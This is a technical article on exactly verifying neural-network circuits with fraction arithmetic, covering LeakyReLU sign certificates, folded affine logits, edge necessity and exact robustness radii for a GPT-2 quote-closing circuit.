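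A rough calculation suggests that pre-activations of exactly zero are very rare in a network with ordinary trained weights. Every float32 number between 1/32 and 1/16 is a multiple of 2^−28, so the product of two of them is a multiple of 2^−56. A sum of such products ranging over an interval of length 1 has about 2^56, or 7 × 10^16, possible values. If values near zero are about as likely as the others, fewer than one pre-activation in 10^16 is exactly zero. Even a check with ten million pre-activations would be very unlikely to include one.

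Networks with more structure can have many more zero pre-activations. When engineers prune a neuron by setting its weights and bias to zero, its pre-activation is zero on every input. Small whole-number weights also make cancellation common. If a pre-activation is the sum of 100 terms, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, it is zero about 8% of the time. Hand-made examples like the one here use simple fractions, which also cancel easily. A verifier therefore needs a correct rule for zero, even if a typical language model rarely triggers it.

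### When an earlier value can vary

The sign certificate applies to one input. If the input or an intermediate value can vary, the sign of a pre-activation may vary too, and an exact verifier may need both branches. The exact algorithm in the 2025 paper by Antal and colleagues needs only one branch if the pre-activation's lowest possible value is at least 0 or its highest is at most 0.

Suppose x1 in the example ranges from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t. As long as t is at most 1/4, z1 never becomes negative and z2 never becomes positive, so neurons 1 and 2 each need only one branch. But z3 ranges from −t to t, so neuron 3 needs both branches for every positive t.

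A verifier can also keep the branches found at the original input and try to prove that they hold for the whole range. If they don't, it has to return "unknown", even when the network's decision never changes. In a small retrained model with Somani's BandNorm, 64 of the 128 inputs for each task lay so close to a boundary between BandNorm's branches that the proof failed, even for disturbances of only 0.001. Somani found no disturbance that changed a decision. A matching model without normalization passed at every disturbance size he tested, up to 0.01.

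The disturbances in these tests enter at the final residual, the vector from which the network computes its logits. No LeakyReLU comes after that point, so the disturbances cannot change the sign of any LeakyReLU input. Somani can therefore fix the signs for each prompt and still leave the disturbance as a variable.

### Activations that jump

The overlap at zero is safe because LeakyReLU is continuous, so both of its formulas give the same value there. It would not be safe for the unit step function, which Antal and colleagues also cover. That function returns 0 below a threshold and 1 at or above it. Suppose neuron 3 used a unit step with threshold 0. Since z3 = 0, the correct activation would be 1, but a checker with overlapping conditions would also accept the "below the threshold" branch, which gives 0. Logit A contains the term 3·a3, so the checker would accept two certificates whose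 values for A differ by 3, at least one of which would be false.

For a function that jumps, the conditions must therefore not overlap: z < 0 for one branch and z ≥ 0 for the other. Antal and colleagues build this into their general method, which allows jumps and divides the number line into intervals that share no points. In general, if the formulas m1·z + s1 and m2·z + s2 meet at a threshold c, a checker can safely include c in both branches exactly when

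m1·c + s1 = m2·c + s2

Sparsemax similarly gives the same weights whether or not a score equal to its threshold τ is included. For the scores 1/2 and −1/2, using only the larger score gives τ = (1/2 − 1)/1 = −1/2, which equals the smaller score. Including the smaller score gives τ = (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 again, so the weights are 1 and 0 either way.

### An untrusted program can propose the signs

The soundness proof doesn't depend on where the certificate came from, so the branch for every neuron can come from an ordinary floating-point run, as long as an exact checker confirms each one. Gokavarapu applies the same principle to region verifiers, where a solver may use floating point internally as long as it exports fractions that a separate program can check exactly.

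To see how the checker catches a wrong sign, take a neuron with the pre-activation

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − 1/2

The exact value of the sum is 1/2. Summing from left to right in single precision gives 0 for the first three terms, as before, and so −1/2 for the whole sum. The proposed entry from the floating-point run is therefore "multiply". The exact checker computes z = 1/2, which fails the condition z ≤ 0, and rejects the entry. Without the check, a slope of 1/10 would have given an activation of 1/20 instead of 1/2.

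The proposed sign is most likely to be wrong when z is close to zero, where a small rounding error can change it. A wrong sign requires a correction or a new certificate, but it can't lead to a false proof. If z is exactly zero, the proposed sign doesn't matter.

For a single input, proposed signs save almost no computation, because the checker has to compute every z exactly anyway and reading the sign of a fraction is trivial. The certificate is mainly useful as a record that lets a second program recompute the pre-activations and find the first neuron where its result differs.

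Over a region of inputs, a proof from an untrusted program can save much more time, since finding the right case splits takes a search and checking them doesn't. In tests by Desmartin and colleagues on a network that predicts vehicle collisions, Marabou took 5.40 seconds on average to solve a query, while its built-in checker took 0.003 seconds to check the proof. That checker uses floating point, which is one reason Desmartin and colleagues built another that computes exactly.

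## Computing the exact logits and checking properties with them

The sign of each neuron's pre-activation determines which LeakyReLU branch it takes. With the branches fixed, the network at a given input is a chain of affine maps, and substituting the input gives one logit per candidate. Claims about the network's decisions can then be checked by comparing these logits.

### The folded form

Let S be the diagonal matrix of a layer's chosen branches, with entries 1 and α. A network with two LeakyReLU layers computes

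h1 = S1(W1x + b1)

h2 = S2(W2h1 + b2)

logits = W3h2 + b3

where h1 and h2 are the vectors of activations. Substituting the first line into the second, and the second into the third, gives

logits = Mx + c

M = W3 S2 W2 S1 W1

c = W3 S2 W2 S1 b1 + W3 S2 b2 + b3

For a fixed input x, the network therefore multiplies x by a product of matrices and adds a constant. Each bias passes through all the layers above it, so b1 is multiplied by four matrices and b3 by none.

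The formula holds for any number of LeakyReLU layers, as Huang, Xu and Zhang (2022) proved by induction on the number of layers in *Convergence of Deep Neural Networks with General Activation Functions and Pooling*. They were studying whether a network's output converges as its depth grows without limit, not verification, but they needed the same algebra. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) contains the ReLU version, with 0 and 1 on the diagonals. A 0 removes a neuron's contribution from the product instead of shrinking it as α does.

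A verifier can compute the logits without computing M. It can work from right to left, computing h1 from x, h2 from h1 and the logits from h2, so it only multiplies matrices by vectors. Multiplying the matrices together is useful when many inputs can share the result.

### The example's logits

In the example network, the activations at the input (1/2, 1/4) are a1 = 1/4, a2 = −1/40 and a3 = 0. Substituting them into the last affine map gives

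A = 2 · 1/4 − 1/40 + 3 · 0 = 19/40

B = 1/4 + 2 · 1/40 + 0 + 1/10 = 16/40

The margin of A over B is 3/40, so A wins.

Multiplying out the matrices instead gives formulas in x1 and x2, one set for each of the two valid certificates:

| Branch recorded for neuron 3 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| keep | 49/10 · x1 − 79/10 · x2 | 11/5 · x1 − 16/5 · x2 + 1/10 |
| multiply | 11/5 · x1 − 5/2 · x2 | 13/10 · x1 − 7/5 · x2 + 1/10 |

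At (1/2, 1/4), both rows give 19/40 and 16/40.

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studies a closely related object, the "knowledge matrix" of a network at one input. It has a row for each output, a column for each input coordinate and a last column for the biases, and each row sums exactly to a logit. With "keep" recorded for neuron 3, the row for A in the example would be

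98/40, −79/40, 0

and the row for B would be 44/40, −32/40, 4/40. The general construction finds each neuron's slope by dividing its activation by its pre-activation. For neuron 3 this is 0/0, and the theorem on which Armenta builds accordingly assumes that no pre-activation is zero. Choosing the slope by sign avoids the division, so folding needs no such assumption.

### Exact contraction

With fractions, (W3S2)W2 and W3(S2W2) are exactly equal, though they can differ in floating point. A verifier that works in fractions can therefore use exact contraction, which means multiplying neighbouring matrices together in advance, in any grouping, as long as none of them changes from prompt to prompt.

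The candidates for it in Somani's circuit come after the first MLP. An attention head normally works in three steps. It applies a value map W_V to the vector at each earlier position, adds up the results using the attention weights, and applies an output map W_O to the sum. The unembedding W_U, the model's last linear map, then produces logits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that, for given attention weights, the whole head is linear and its path to the logits depends only on the product of the three matrices:

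contribution to the logits = sum over positions j of w_j · (W_U W_O W_V) · v_j

Here v_j is the vector the head reads at position j, and w_j is the attention weight of that position. In a program head, w_j depends only on the prompt.

The product W_U W_O W_V is the same for every prompt, and a claim about two quotation marks needs only two rows of W_U. In the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries and whose heads use 64, the three factors are 2 × 768, 768 × 64 and 64 × 768, so their product is 2 × 768. The MLP's second weight matrix is also fixed, and multiplying the product by it gives a 2 × 3,072 table, with one number per quotation mark for each MLP neuron. The constants from biases and the former LayerNorms can be multiplied through in the same way.

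What remains for each prompt is short:

1. Apply the rule to find the positions and their weights.
2. Compute the first MLP's pre-activations at those positions as fractions.
3. Read their signs and choose the branches.
4. Multiply the activations by the table, add the results with their weights, and add the constants.

Contraction can't extend back past the LeakyReLUs, because S differs between prompts. Without an MLP, it could extend further. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer, attention-only transformer with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The model's embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices multiply into a single 64 × 64 table, which gives the effect of attending to any token on any logit.

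Elhage and colleagues warn that running a model with its matrices multiplied out "would be horribly inefficient", since it replaces two thin matrices with one large square one. But multiplying them out is more efficient when the output is restricted to two candidates. At the sizes above, applying the maps one by one after the LeakyReLUs takes about 2.5 million multiplications per position, while the 2 × 3,072 table takes 6,144.

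The example is too small to save much, but it has a contracted form too. Subtracting B's weights from A's once gives

A − B = a1 + 3 · a2 + 2 · a3 − 1/10

and any new input then needs only its three activations. For the input (1/2, 1/8), the activations are 3/8, −3/80 and 1/4, and the margin is 53/80.

### Checking three kinds of claim

Somani checks three properties that concern decisions on listed prompts. All of them reduce to the signs of margins.

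**Agreement with a reference program.** For each prompt, a short program P returns the correct candidate. For quote closing, this is the mark that matches the unmatched opening quote. The circuit agrees with P on a prompt if the logit of P's candidate is greater than that of every other candidate. The property holds if the circuit agrees with P on every prompt. With two candidates, this takes one comparison per prompt. If P returned "A" in the example, the logit difference would be 3/40, which is positive, so the circuit would agree with P.

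**Equal decisions on paired inputs.** This property, which Somani calls invariance, requires two prompts that differ only in something irrelevant to the task to have margins with the same sign. The margins may differ in size. For example, if (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/8) were such a pair, their margins would be 3/40 and 53/80. Both are positive, so the pair would pass, although the second margin is almost nine times the first.

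**Edge necessity.** An edge is a connection through which one part of the circuit adds its output to the input of another. The verifier sets that contribution to zero, computes the logits again and looks for a prompt on which the decision changes. A single such prompt, called a witness, shows that the edge is necessary. In the example, three edges lead into A:

| Contribution set to zero | A | B | Decision |
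|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19/40 | 16/40 | A |
| 2 · a1 | −1/40 | 16/40 | B |
| a2 | 20/40 | 16/40 | A |
| 3 · a3 | 19/40 | 16/40 | A |

The input is a witness for the first edge but not for the second or third. On a domain containing only it, those two edges are unnecessary. The third is unnecessary because a3 is zero for this input.

Somani treats setting the contribution to zero as part of the claim, because the outcome can depend on how one removes an edge. A common alternative is to replace the contribution with its average over the domain. If the domain consists of (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/8), zeroing 2 · a1 in A changes the decision to B on both inputs, but replacing it with its average, 5/8, leaves the decision at A on both. The edge is therefore necessary under zeroing but not under averaging, even though the arithmetic is exact in both cases.

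Necessity also applies to each edge separately, so deleting two edges can break the circuit even if each is unnecessary on its own. A circuit whose edges are all necessary may not be the smallest one that works.

### Ties

The decision d_T(F, x) is defined only when one logit is larger than all the others. If the bias in B were 7/40 instead of 1/10, both logits in the example would be 19/40 and the decision would be undefined. The argmax function in NumPy, a standard numerical library for Python, would return the first of the tied entries without reporting the tie, so the answer would depend on the order of the candidates.

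With exact arithmetic, we can tell whether two logits tie by checking whether the numerator of their margin is zero. Rounding can hide a tie or create a false one. Whether a tie counts against the claim depends on the rule for ties stated with the claim.

Trained weights rarely produce tied logits by chance, for the same reason that they rarely produce a pre-activation of exactly zero, but deleting edges can create ties. Cutting the only edge into an output layer with no bias gives both candidates a logit of 0, so the tie rule determines whether the decision counts as changed. In Somani's circuit, the shift left over from the final LayerNorm should prevent this because it still adds a constant to each logit.

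### The earlier encoding kept every variable

Before folding, Somani handed the circuit to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a list of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. For the example, with the claim that A wins, the list would be:

- x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1/4;
- z1 = x1 − x2, and the corresponding equations for z2 and z3;
- (z1 ≥ 0 and a1 = z1) or (z1 ≤ 0 and a1 = z1/10), and the same for neurons 2 and 3;
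- the two equations for A and B;
- A ≤ B.

The last constraint negates the claim, so any values that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample. If no such values exist, the claim is true.

Somani calls this encoding monolithic. For the quote circuit, it has 9,216 LeakyReLU constraints per input, and one input took over eight minutes. Each MLP in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, and 9,216 is three times that, so the encoding probably covers three positions in the prompt.

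Once the input is fixed, each equation determines the next variable, and each z determines which branch of its "or" applies. Folding works through them in that order and leaves the solver with a comparison of constants such as 19/40 ≤ 16/40, which is false. Somani reports no measurable solver time for these comparisons and describes the problem as "exact arithmetic without search".

The monolithic encoding is still useful as a check. It has no contraction step, so a mistake in multiplying the matrices would make the two methods disagree. Because both methods produce fractions, their results can be tested for exact equality. A floating-point comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, which can mask a small bug. Somani compared the methods on only eight prompts, but the contracted table is the same for all prompts, so most errors in it would show up on any of them.

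### The result for the quote circuit

The 1,280 prompts came from a generator that ignores the model's outputs. Somani originally divided such prompts into a development set and a "gate", a test set that he opened only after selecting a circuit and never reused as a test. In the final round of that protocol, the quote circuit failed on one prompt, which ended the attempt. He then combined that round's development and gate prompts into the declared domain, recorded their hashes so that any change to the list would be detectable, and built the program-head version on that domain.

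The exact checks gave these results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference program | 1,280 of 1,280 |
| Invariance | 1,280 of 1,280 |
| Edge necessity | 640 witnesses for each of the three edges |

Agreement is the most informative of the three, because the other two nearly follow from it. For example, invariance holds on a pair of prompts if the circuit matches the reference program on both and the program gives both the same answer.

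The witness counts have a similar explanation. The three edges form a chain from the embedding to the logits, so if any edge is cut, only constants reach the logits. As long as the rule gives the positions it selects the same total weight on every prompt, the cut circuit always has the same two logits and picks the same quote. If half of the prompts call for each kind of quote, exactly 640 decisions change, whichever quote the cut circuit picks. This explanation is an inference from the circuit's shape, but it fits all three counts. It also implies that a chain that gives both answers somewhere in the domain is very unlikely to fail the test.

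Somani also preserved a counterexample from outside the domain. One is enough to refute the wider claim that the circuit works on all prompts.

### What the proofs cover

The proofs concern the circuit that Somani constructed and calibrated. Several nearby statements have a weaker status:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The circuit picks the right quote on the 1,280 prompts | proved |
| The full model with program heads does so too | measured, in ordinary runs |
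| The original GPT-2 closes quotes this way | not claimed |
| The right quote outranks every other token | not claimed |
| The circuit works on prompts outside the list | refuted as a general claim |
| A bracket circuit works at GPT-2 scale | not proved |

The proofs establish only which of the two quote marks, single or double, gets the higher logit from the circuit. An ordinary word could still get a higher logit than both, in which case the model wouldn't close the quotation.

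For brackets, Somani proved all the properties for a six-edge circuit in a model with only about 8,000 parameters. He did not count the comparable circuit in the GPT-2-sized model as a sparse success because it was too large.

The edges are necessary within the isolated circuit, but the full model may hardly need them. Cutting an edge in the circuit changes 640 decisions, while the full model still gets 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions right without its program heads.

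Finally, the same 1,280 prompts were used to choose the rule, calibrate the heads, extract the circuit again and verify it. In machine learning, this reuse would disqualify a test score. The proof is still valid because it covers only this fixed list, but it gives no evidence about how often the circuit would succeed on new prompts, and Somani doesn't claim that it does.

### Would running the 1,280 prompts be enough?

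One could object that checking a finite list of prompts doesn't require a formal method, because it is enough to run the circuit on each prompt and compare its answers with the reference program's.

Gross and colleagues treat running a model on every possible input as a proof of its accuracy, which they call the "brute-force proof". Their toy models find the largest of several numbers between 0 and 63. For models that take four numbers, the proof gives the true accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 2^47 floating-point operations. For twenty numbers it would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. A proof that uses knowledge of the model's mechanism ran in under two minutes for twenty numbers, but could only guarantee an accuracy of 88.4%.

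Somani accepts that the objection holds for agreement with the reference program. But he argues that the formal version can express, in one language, claims about all prompts, claims that a witness exists, and claims about continuous disturbances. It also returns a concrete counterexample when a claim fails.

For decisions on a list of prompts, most of this defence is weak, because a loop over the prompts also finds witnesses and counterexamples. In a separate experiment, Somani tested short programs as explanations of another quote circuit. One program agreed with the circuit on the whole dataset used to select the program, but the solver found a three-token input (exclamation mark, double quote, exclamation mark) on which they differed. This is a good reason to check the whole domain instead of a sample, but not a reason to use a solver, since the domain was finite and a loop would have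 found the same input.

Folded verification enumerates every prompt once, as a loop would, so checking all possible inputs would be just as infeasible. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts.

The exact check differs from a floating-point loop in its arithmetic, which probably didn't change any result for this circuit. The circuit had already picked the right quote on all 1,280 prompts in ordinary runs, and the exact check confirmed every one. In single precision, Somani's models before and after merging the normalizations differed by at most 0.0000658 in any logit. Errors of that size can reverse a decision only if the margin is below about 0.00013. If every margin is well above that, the two loops will agree, and the main benefit of exact arithmetic is that nobody has to estimate the rounding error to trust the result.

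Exactness matters more when margins are tiny, when ties can occur, or when two teams want to compare results without agreeing on a tolerance. It would also help with checking prompts beyond the 1,280 on the list. In Somani's circuit, the first MLP receives only the embedding at its own position, so the head's input from that position depends only on the token and its position. If the head's rule always selected exactly one position, and that position always held one of two opening-quote tokens, then with a context of 1,024 positions, a table of 2,048 exact evaluations would determine the circuit's decision for every prompt that fits. Somani doesn't report such a table, and the counterexample outside the domain means that at least one entry or one application of the rule would be wrong. But the table would cover, with a finite calculation, a set of prompts far too large to check one by one.

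## The exact robustness radius when a perturbation is left as a variable

Evaluating any list of prompts compares only fixed numbers, but Somani's fourth property, final-residual robustness, covers a continuous range of disturbances. The final residual is the vector that the last linear map turns into logits. The property requires the decision on each listed prompt to stay the same when every entry of this vector changes by up to ε. Checking it takes one exact comparison per prompt and competitor.

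### Logits that contain a variable

Let r be the final residual for a prompt and η (eta) a disturbance, which is a vector of the same length. No LeakyReLU comes after r, so Somani's verifier can fold everything up to that point into fractions and keep η as a symbol. If token t has the weight row w_t and the constant b_t, its disturbed logit is

w_t · (r + η) + b_t = (undisturbed logit of t) + w_t · η

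The first term is a known fraction and the second is linear in η. The circuit's final LayerNorm is now a fixed affine map, so the rows w_t can include it.

Subtracting the logit of a competitor s from that of the chosen output c gives the disturbed margin

m_s + d_s · η

where m_s is the undisturbed margin and d_s = w_c − w_s is the difference between the two rows.

The same algebra works wherever a disturbance enters after the last LeakyReLU. In the example network, it can enter at the activations (a1, a2, a3). A has weights (2, 1, 3) and B has weights (1, −2, 1), so A's row minus B's row is (1, 3, 2).

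### The condition and the radius

Each entry of η lies between −ε and ε, so entry i can lower the margin by at most ε times the absolute value of d_i. Together, the entries can lower it by at most ε · ‖d_s‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖d_s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in d_s. The chosen output therefore beats s under every permitted disturbance if

m_s > ε · ‖d_s‖₁

The robustness radius ρ is the smallest value of m_s / ‖d_s‖₁ over all competitors. If a competitor has the same weight row as the chosen output, the norm is zero and no perturbation can change the margin, so its ratio counts as infinite.

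In the example, the margin is 3/40 and the norm is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, so ρ = 1/80.

With more than two candidates, one other than the runner-up can limit the radius. Suppose a third candidate C trails A by 1/10, and the difference between their rows has an L1 norm of 20. The ratio of gap to norm is 1/200, so C can tie with A at a smaller perturbation than B can, even though C starts further behind.

### Why the radius is exact

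So far, the argument shows only that the condition is sound. A formula that always returned half the exact radius would also be sound, so soundness does not establish exactness. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) call the same condition for linear classifiers "exact" in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, but their written proof covers only soundness.

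To show that ρ can't be any larger, take the competitor with the smallest ratio and choose the disturbance that hurts the margin most:

- η_i = −ε where d_i is positive;
- η_i = ε where d_i is negative;
- η_i = 0 where d_i is zero.

Then d · η = −ε · ‖d‖₁, and the margin is m − ε · ‖d‖₁, which is zero at ε = ρ. Every ε below ρ is therefore safe, and any ε above ρ permits a disturbance that makes the margin negative and changes the decision.

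In the example, all three entries of d are positive, so the worst perturbation lowers every activation by ε. A falls by 6ε, while B stays the same because its weights add up to zero.

| ε | A | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 83/200 | 80/200 | A |
| 1/80 | 80/200 | 80/200 | tie |
| 1/50 | 71/200 | 80/200 | B |

The radius changes with the norm used to limit the disturbance. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the general formula for a linear classifier, which divides the margin by the dual norm of d. When the limit is on each entry, the dual norm is the L1 norm. When the limit is on the sum of the absolute entries, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of d, which is 3 in the example and gives a radius of 1/40. When the limit is on Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of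 d, which is √14 and gives a radius of about 0.0200.

That last radius is irrational. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) handles such lengths by taking an upper bound on the square root. A verifier can also test a given ε exactly by squaring both sides and checking whether m² > 14ε². Somani's limit on each entry needs no square root, so the radius is a fraction.

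LeanVerifier, an unreleased research preview, checks the same L1 condition in the proof-checking language Lean, for classifiers that compute one affine score from exact fractions. It doesn't support neural networks. But with two candidates, the part of a folded circuit after the final residual is a single-score affine classifier with exact fractions, so a tool of this kind could in principle check the last step.

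### When ε equals the radius

At ε = ρ the worst disturbance produces a tie, so whether the property holds depends on the tie rule. Under Somani's strict inequality, the example passes for every ε below 1/80 and fails at 1/80. Croce and colleagues also count a tie as a changed decision, so ρ is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the decision. If the claim requires a margin of at least zero rather than greater than zero, the example also passes at 1/80.

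LeanVerifier counts a score of exactly zero as not positive. If a disturbance can move the score to zero but no further, it can therefore overturn a positive decision but not a negative one. LeanVerifier's strict condition certifies neither decision in this case, so it is slightly incomplete for negative decisions.

### The radii of the quote circuit

Somani required the quote circuit to withstand ε = 0.01 on all 1,280 prompts. It did, and the exact radii, here rounded to five places, were:

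| | Radius |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.01515 |
| Median | 0.02261 |
| Largest | 0.03640 |

Even the weakest prompt tolerates about 50% more than the requirement.

The circuit always compares the same two tokens, so the row difference is the same on every prompt apart from its sign. Each radius is therefore the prompt's margin divided by the same constant, and the largest margin is only 2.4 times the smallest.

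Given these radii, rounding is also very unlikely to have affected any decision. An error of the size that Somani measured between his merged and unmerged models could reverse a decision only if the margin was below about 0.00013. With a radius of at least 0.01515, a margin that small would require the difference between the two rows to have an L1 norm below 0.009. The rows would then differ by an average of only about 0.00001 across their 768 entries, and the trained weights of two different tokens almost certainly differ by far more.

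Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, recommend reporting the distribution of radii, because a pass rate at one ε doesn't give each input's radius. This takes a lot of computation for the image classifiers they study, because they have to run a complete verifier at several values of ε for each image, and some runs exceed the time or memory limit. The search also leaves a gap, at least as wide as its step size, between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest one known to be harmful. For the quote circuit, one division gives each radius exactly.

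### BandNorm puts a branch after the disturbance

The calculation works only if there are no branches between the perturbation and the logits. Somani's BandNorm breaks this condition because the last normalization comes after the final residual.

BandNorm subtracts the mean from a vector and then handles its positive and negative entries separately. If the absolute values of the entries of one sign add up to more than an upper limit, it shrinks those entries by a common threshold and sets the smallest to zero, much as sparsemax does. If they add up to less than a lower limit, it increases the magnitudes of the nonzero entries. Each combination of these cases has its own affine formula.

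For such a model, Somani's verifier can prove robustness only if the branch recorded at the undisturbed residual holds for every permitted disturbance. It returned "unknown" for his retrained BandNorm model at all four values of ε he tested (0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01) because half of the inputs for each task were too close to a branch boundary. He found no disturbance that changed a decision. The matching model without normalization passed at all four values.

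Crossing a branch boundary can invalidate the proof even where BandNorm's output is continuous. For example, when the total on one side reaches the upper limit, the formulas with and without shrinking agree, because a vector exactly at the limit needs no shrinking. Past that boundary the two formulas can differ, so the recorded formula can give wrong logits, and a proof about it no longer applies to the network.

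The example network fails in the same way if the disturbance enters one step earlier, at the pre-activations (1/4, −1/4, 0). Neuron 3 is exactly at zero, so any positive ε allows values on both sides, and a proof that fixes its branch fails for every ε. Yet the decision is robust. The row difference (1, 3, 2) has only positive entries and LeakyReLU never decreases, so the worst disturbance lowers all three pre-activations by ε. For ε up to 1/4, this leaves a margin of

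3/40 − (1 + 3/10 + 2/10) · ε = 3/40 − (3/2) · ε

which stays positive until ε reaches 1/20. A verifier that recorded "keep" for neuron 3 and skipped the branch check would get 1/44 instead, less than half the true radius. In another network, the same shortcut could give a radius that is too large, and so a false proof.

Croce and colleagues describe when one branch is enough to find the exact radius. They compute the distance from the input to the nearest branch boundary and the distance to the point where the current formula would change the decision. If the second distance is no larger than the first, it is the exact radius. Otherwise, the distance to the branch boundary is only a lower bound on the radius. For half of the inputs to Somani's BandNorm model, that bound was too small to prove even ε = 0.001. Without normalization, there is no branch boundary after the final residual, so the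 second distance is always the exact radius.

A more thorough verifier could continue past the boundary. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, start from the branch combination at the input and search outwards through neighbouring ones, nearest boundary first, until they reach a changed decision. This gives the exact radius for ReLU networks. If the search stops early, it still gives a lower bound, which improves as the search runs. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, but "unknown" in Somani's test reflects his choice of method and doesn't mean that the radius can't be computed.

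The comparison also rests on one training run for each model. Somani's earlier BandNorm model passed its robustness check on all 128 inputs for both tasks. He suspects that a particular class of inputs causes the problem in the retrained model, since exactly half are affected, but he describes the finding as specific to that random seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and then disturbed the input images. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images that a leading verifier could certify averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Somani's result therefore shows that BandNorm can block a fixed-branch proof, but not how often it does.

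### What the radius leaves out

The radius doesn't cover edits to the prompt. If two prompts on the list call for different quote marks, at least one entry of the final residual must differ between them by the sum of their radii or more, even if only the opening quote differs in the text. This is because the margin has to fall to zero and then grow in the other direction to get from one residual to the other. The sum is at least 0.0303, three times the disturbance that Somani required the circuit to withstand.

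It also does not cover disturbances of the embedding or of the first MLP's pre-activations, which can change the sign at a LeakyReLU. Other verifiers allow disturbances before the activations, usually at the input, so they must handle the branches or give looser bounds.

This residual comes from the circuit alone. In the full model, the parts outside the circuit add their outputs to the same vector, and those additions aren't limited to 0.01 per entry, so the circuit's robustness doesn't imply that the full model would make the same decision.

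The radius is pessimistic for some disturbances because it is based on the worst case, in which all 768 entries move against the decision at once. If each entry instead moved by ε in a random direction, the typical change in the margin would be ε times the Euclidean length of d. If the entries of d were all the same size, this would be about 28 times smaller than the worst case. The network may also be unable to produce the worst disturbance. In the example, a positive a1 always comes with a2 = −a1/10, but the disturbance that causes the tie gives a1 = 19/80 and a2 = −3/80.

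A radius of 0.015 can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the residual. In the example, doubling the first layer's weights doubles all three activations, and halving the last layer's weights on them restores the original logits for every input. The network computes the same function, but its radius doubles from 1/80 to 1/40. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports a similar test on a trained digit classifier. Changing the coordinates of a hidden layer and compensating in the next layer left every prediction the same but changed the similarities between hidden vectors. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) removes the dependence on scale by fixing the vector's length at 1, so that a disturbance is a fraction of that length. Without such a convention, the same ε = 0.01 can be a larger relative disturbance in one of Somani's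 small models than in the other.

A decision can be fragile even when the probabilities are stable. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also perturbs the last hidden vector of language models, but estimates how far it can move before the probability distribution changes by more than a chosen amount. Across 309 varied prompts, this estimate was larger when the probabilities were more evenly spread (correlation 0.95) and tended to be smaller when the top token had a larger margin (−0.40). When many tokens have similar probabilities, a small perturbation barely changes any of them, but it can still change which one is most probable.

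## What exact arithmetic costs

Exact arithmetic never rounds, so fractions usually get longer as a calculation goes on. They stayed short in the example network because its weights are small whole numbers. In a GPT-2-sized model, one neuron adds up hundreds of products of 24-bit significands, and the result passes to further layers. Exact computation stays practical because each layer of a LeakyReLU network adds only a fixed number of digits.

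### How denominators grow with depth

Take one layer. Write its weights as U_ih/D and its biases as V_i/D, with one denominator D for all of them. Write the values that enter the layer as A_h/B, again with one shared denominator, and the slope as p/q. The pre-activation of neuron i is then N_i/(DB), where

N_i = sum over h of U_ih · A_h + V_i · B

is a whole number. LeakyReLU turns it into

- q · N_i / (qDB) if N_i is at least 0;
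- p · N_i / (qDB) if N_i is negative.

Each layer therefore multiplies the shared denominator by qD. If the network's inputs have denominator E, the activations of layer j have denominator (qD)^j · E, and its length in bits is

j · log2(qD) + log2(E)

The bit length of the denominators grows linearly with depth. The bit length of the numerators does too, because a layer with n inputs multiplies the largest value by at most about n times the layer's largest weight.

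The total running time grows faster than the length of the activations. Multiplying a fixed-length weight by an activation takes time proportional to the activation's length, and activations get longer with depth, so later layers take longer than earlier ones. For layers of equal width, doubling the depth roughly quadruples the total time.

In the example network, the inputs are 2/4 and 1/4, so B starts at 4. The first layer's weights are whole numbers (D = 1) and the slope is 1/10. The three values of N are 1, −1 and 0, and the activations are 10/40, −1/40 and 0/40. The last layer has D = 10 because of its bias of 1/10, and it gives

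A = (20 · 10 − 10 · 1 + 30 · 0)/400 = 190/400

B = (10 · 10 + 20 · 1 + 10 · 0 + 1 · 40)/400 = 160/400

The logits 190/400 and 160/400 equal 19/40 and 16/40. Since the unreduced fractions share a denominator, comparing 190 with 160 shows which logit is larger without reducing either fraction.

*A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) evaluates ReLU networks this way in an algorithm that finds an input on which a network with too few layers fails to compute the maximum. The algorithm sets D to the product of all the denominators in the network. ReLU multiplies only by 0 or 1, so q is 1 and the denominator at layer j is D^j · E, without the factor q^j that LeakyReLU's slope adds.

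### Multiplying activations together

The denominator's length grows linearly only because the network never multiplies one activation by another. If two activations have denominator B, their product has denominator B², which is twice as long, so each layer that squares its input doubles the length. Starting from 1/3, ten squarings give a denominator of 3^1024, which has 1,624 bits. Ten multiplications by a fixed weight of 1/3 give 3^11, which has 18 bits. After thirty steps, the denominator has about 1.7 billion bits with squaring and 50 bits with the fixed weight.

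In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove a general version of this contrast. They study how hard training is when every number is a fraction and computational work is measured in bits. For piecewise-linear activations, including LeakyReLU, they show that a computer can evaluate a network and its gradient exactly in polynomial time. Each step multiplies by a parameter or adds, so it lengthens a number by at most about the length of the network's description.

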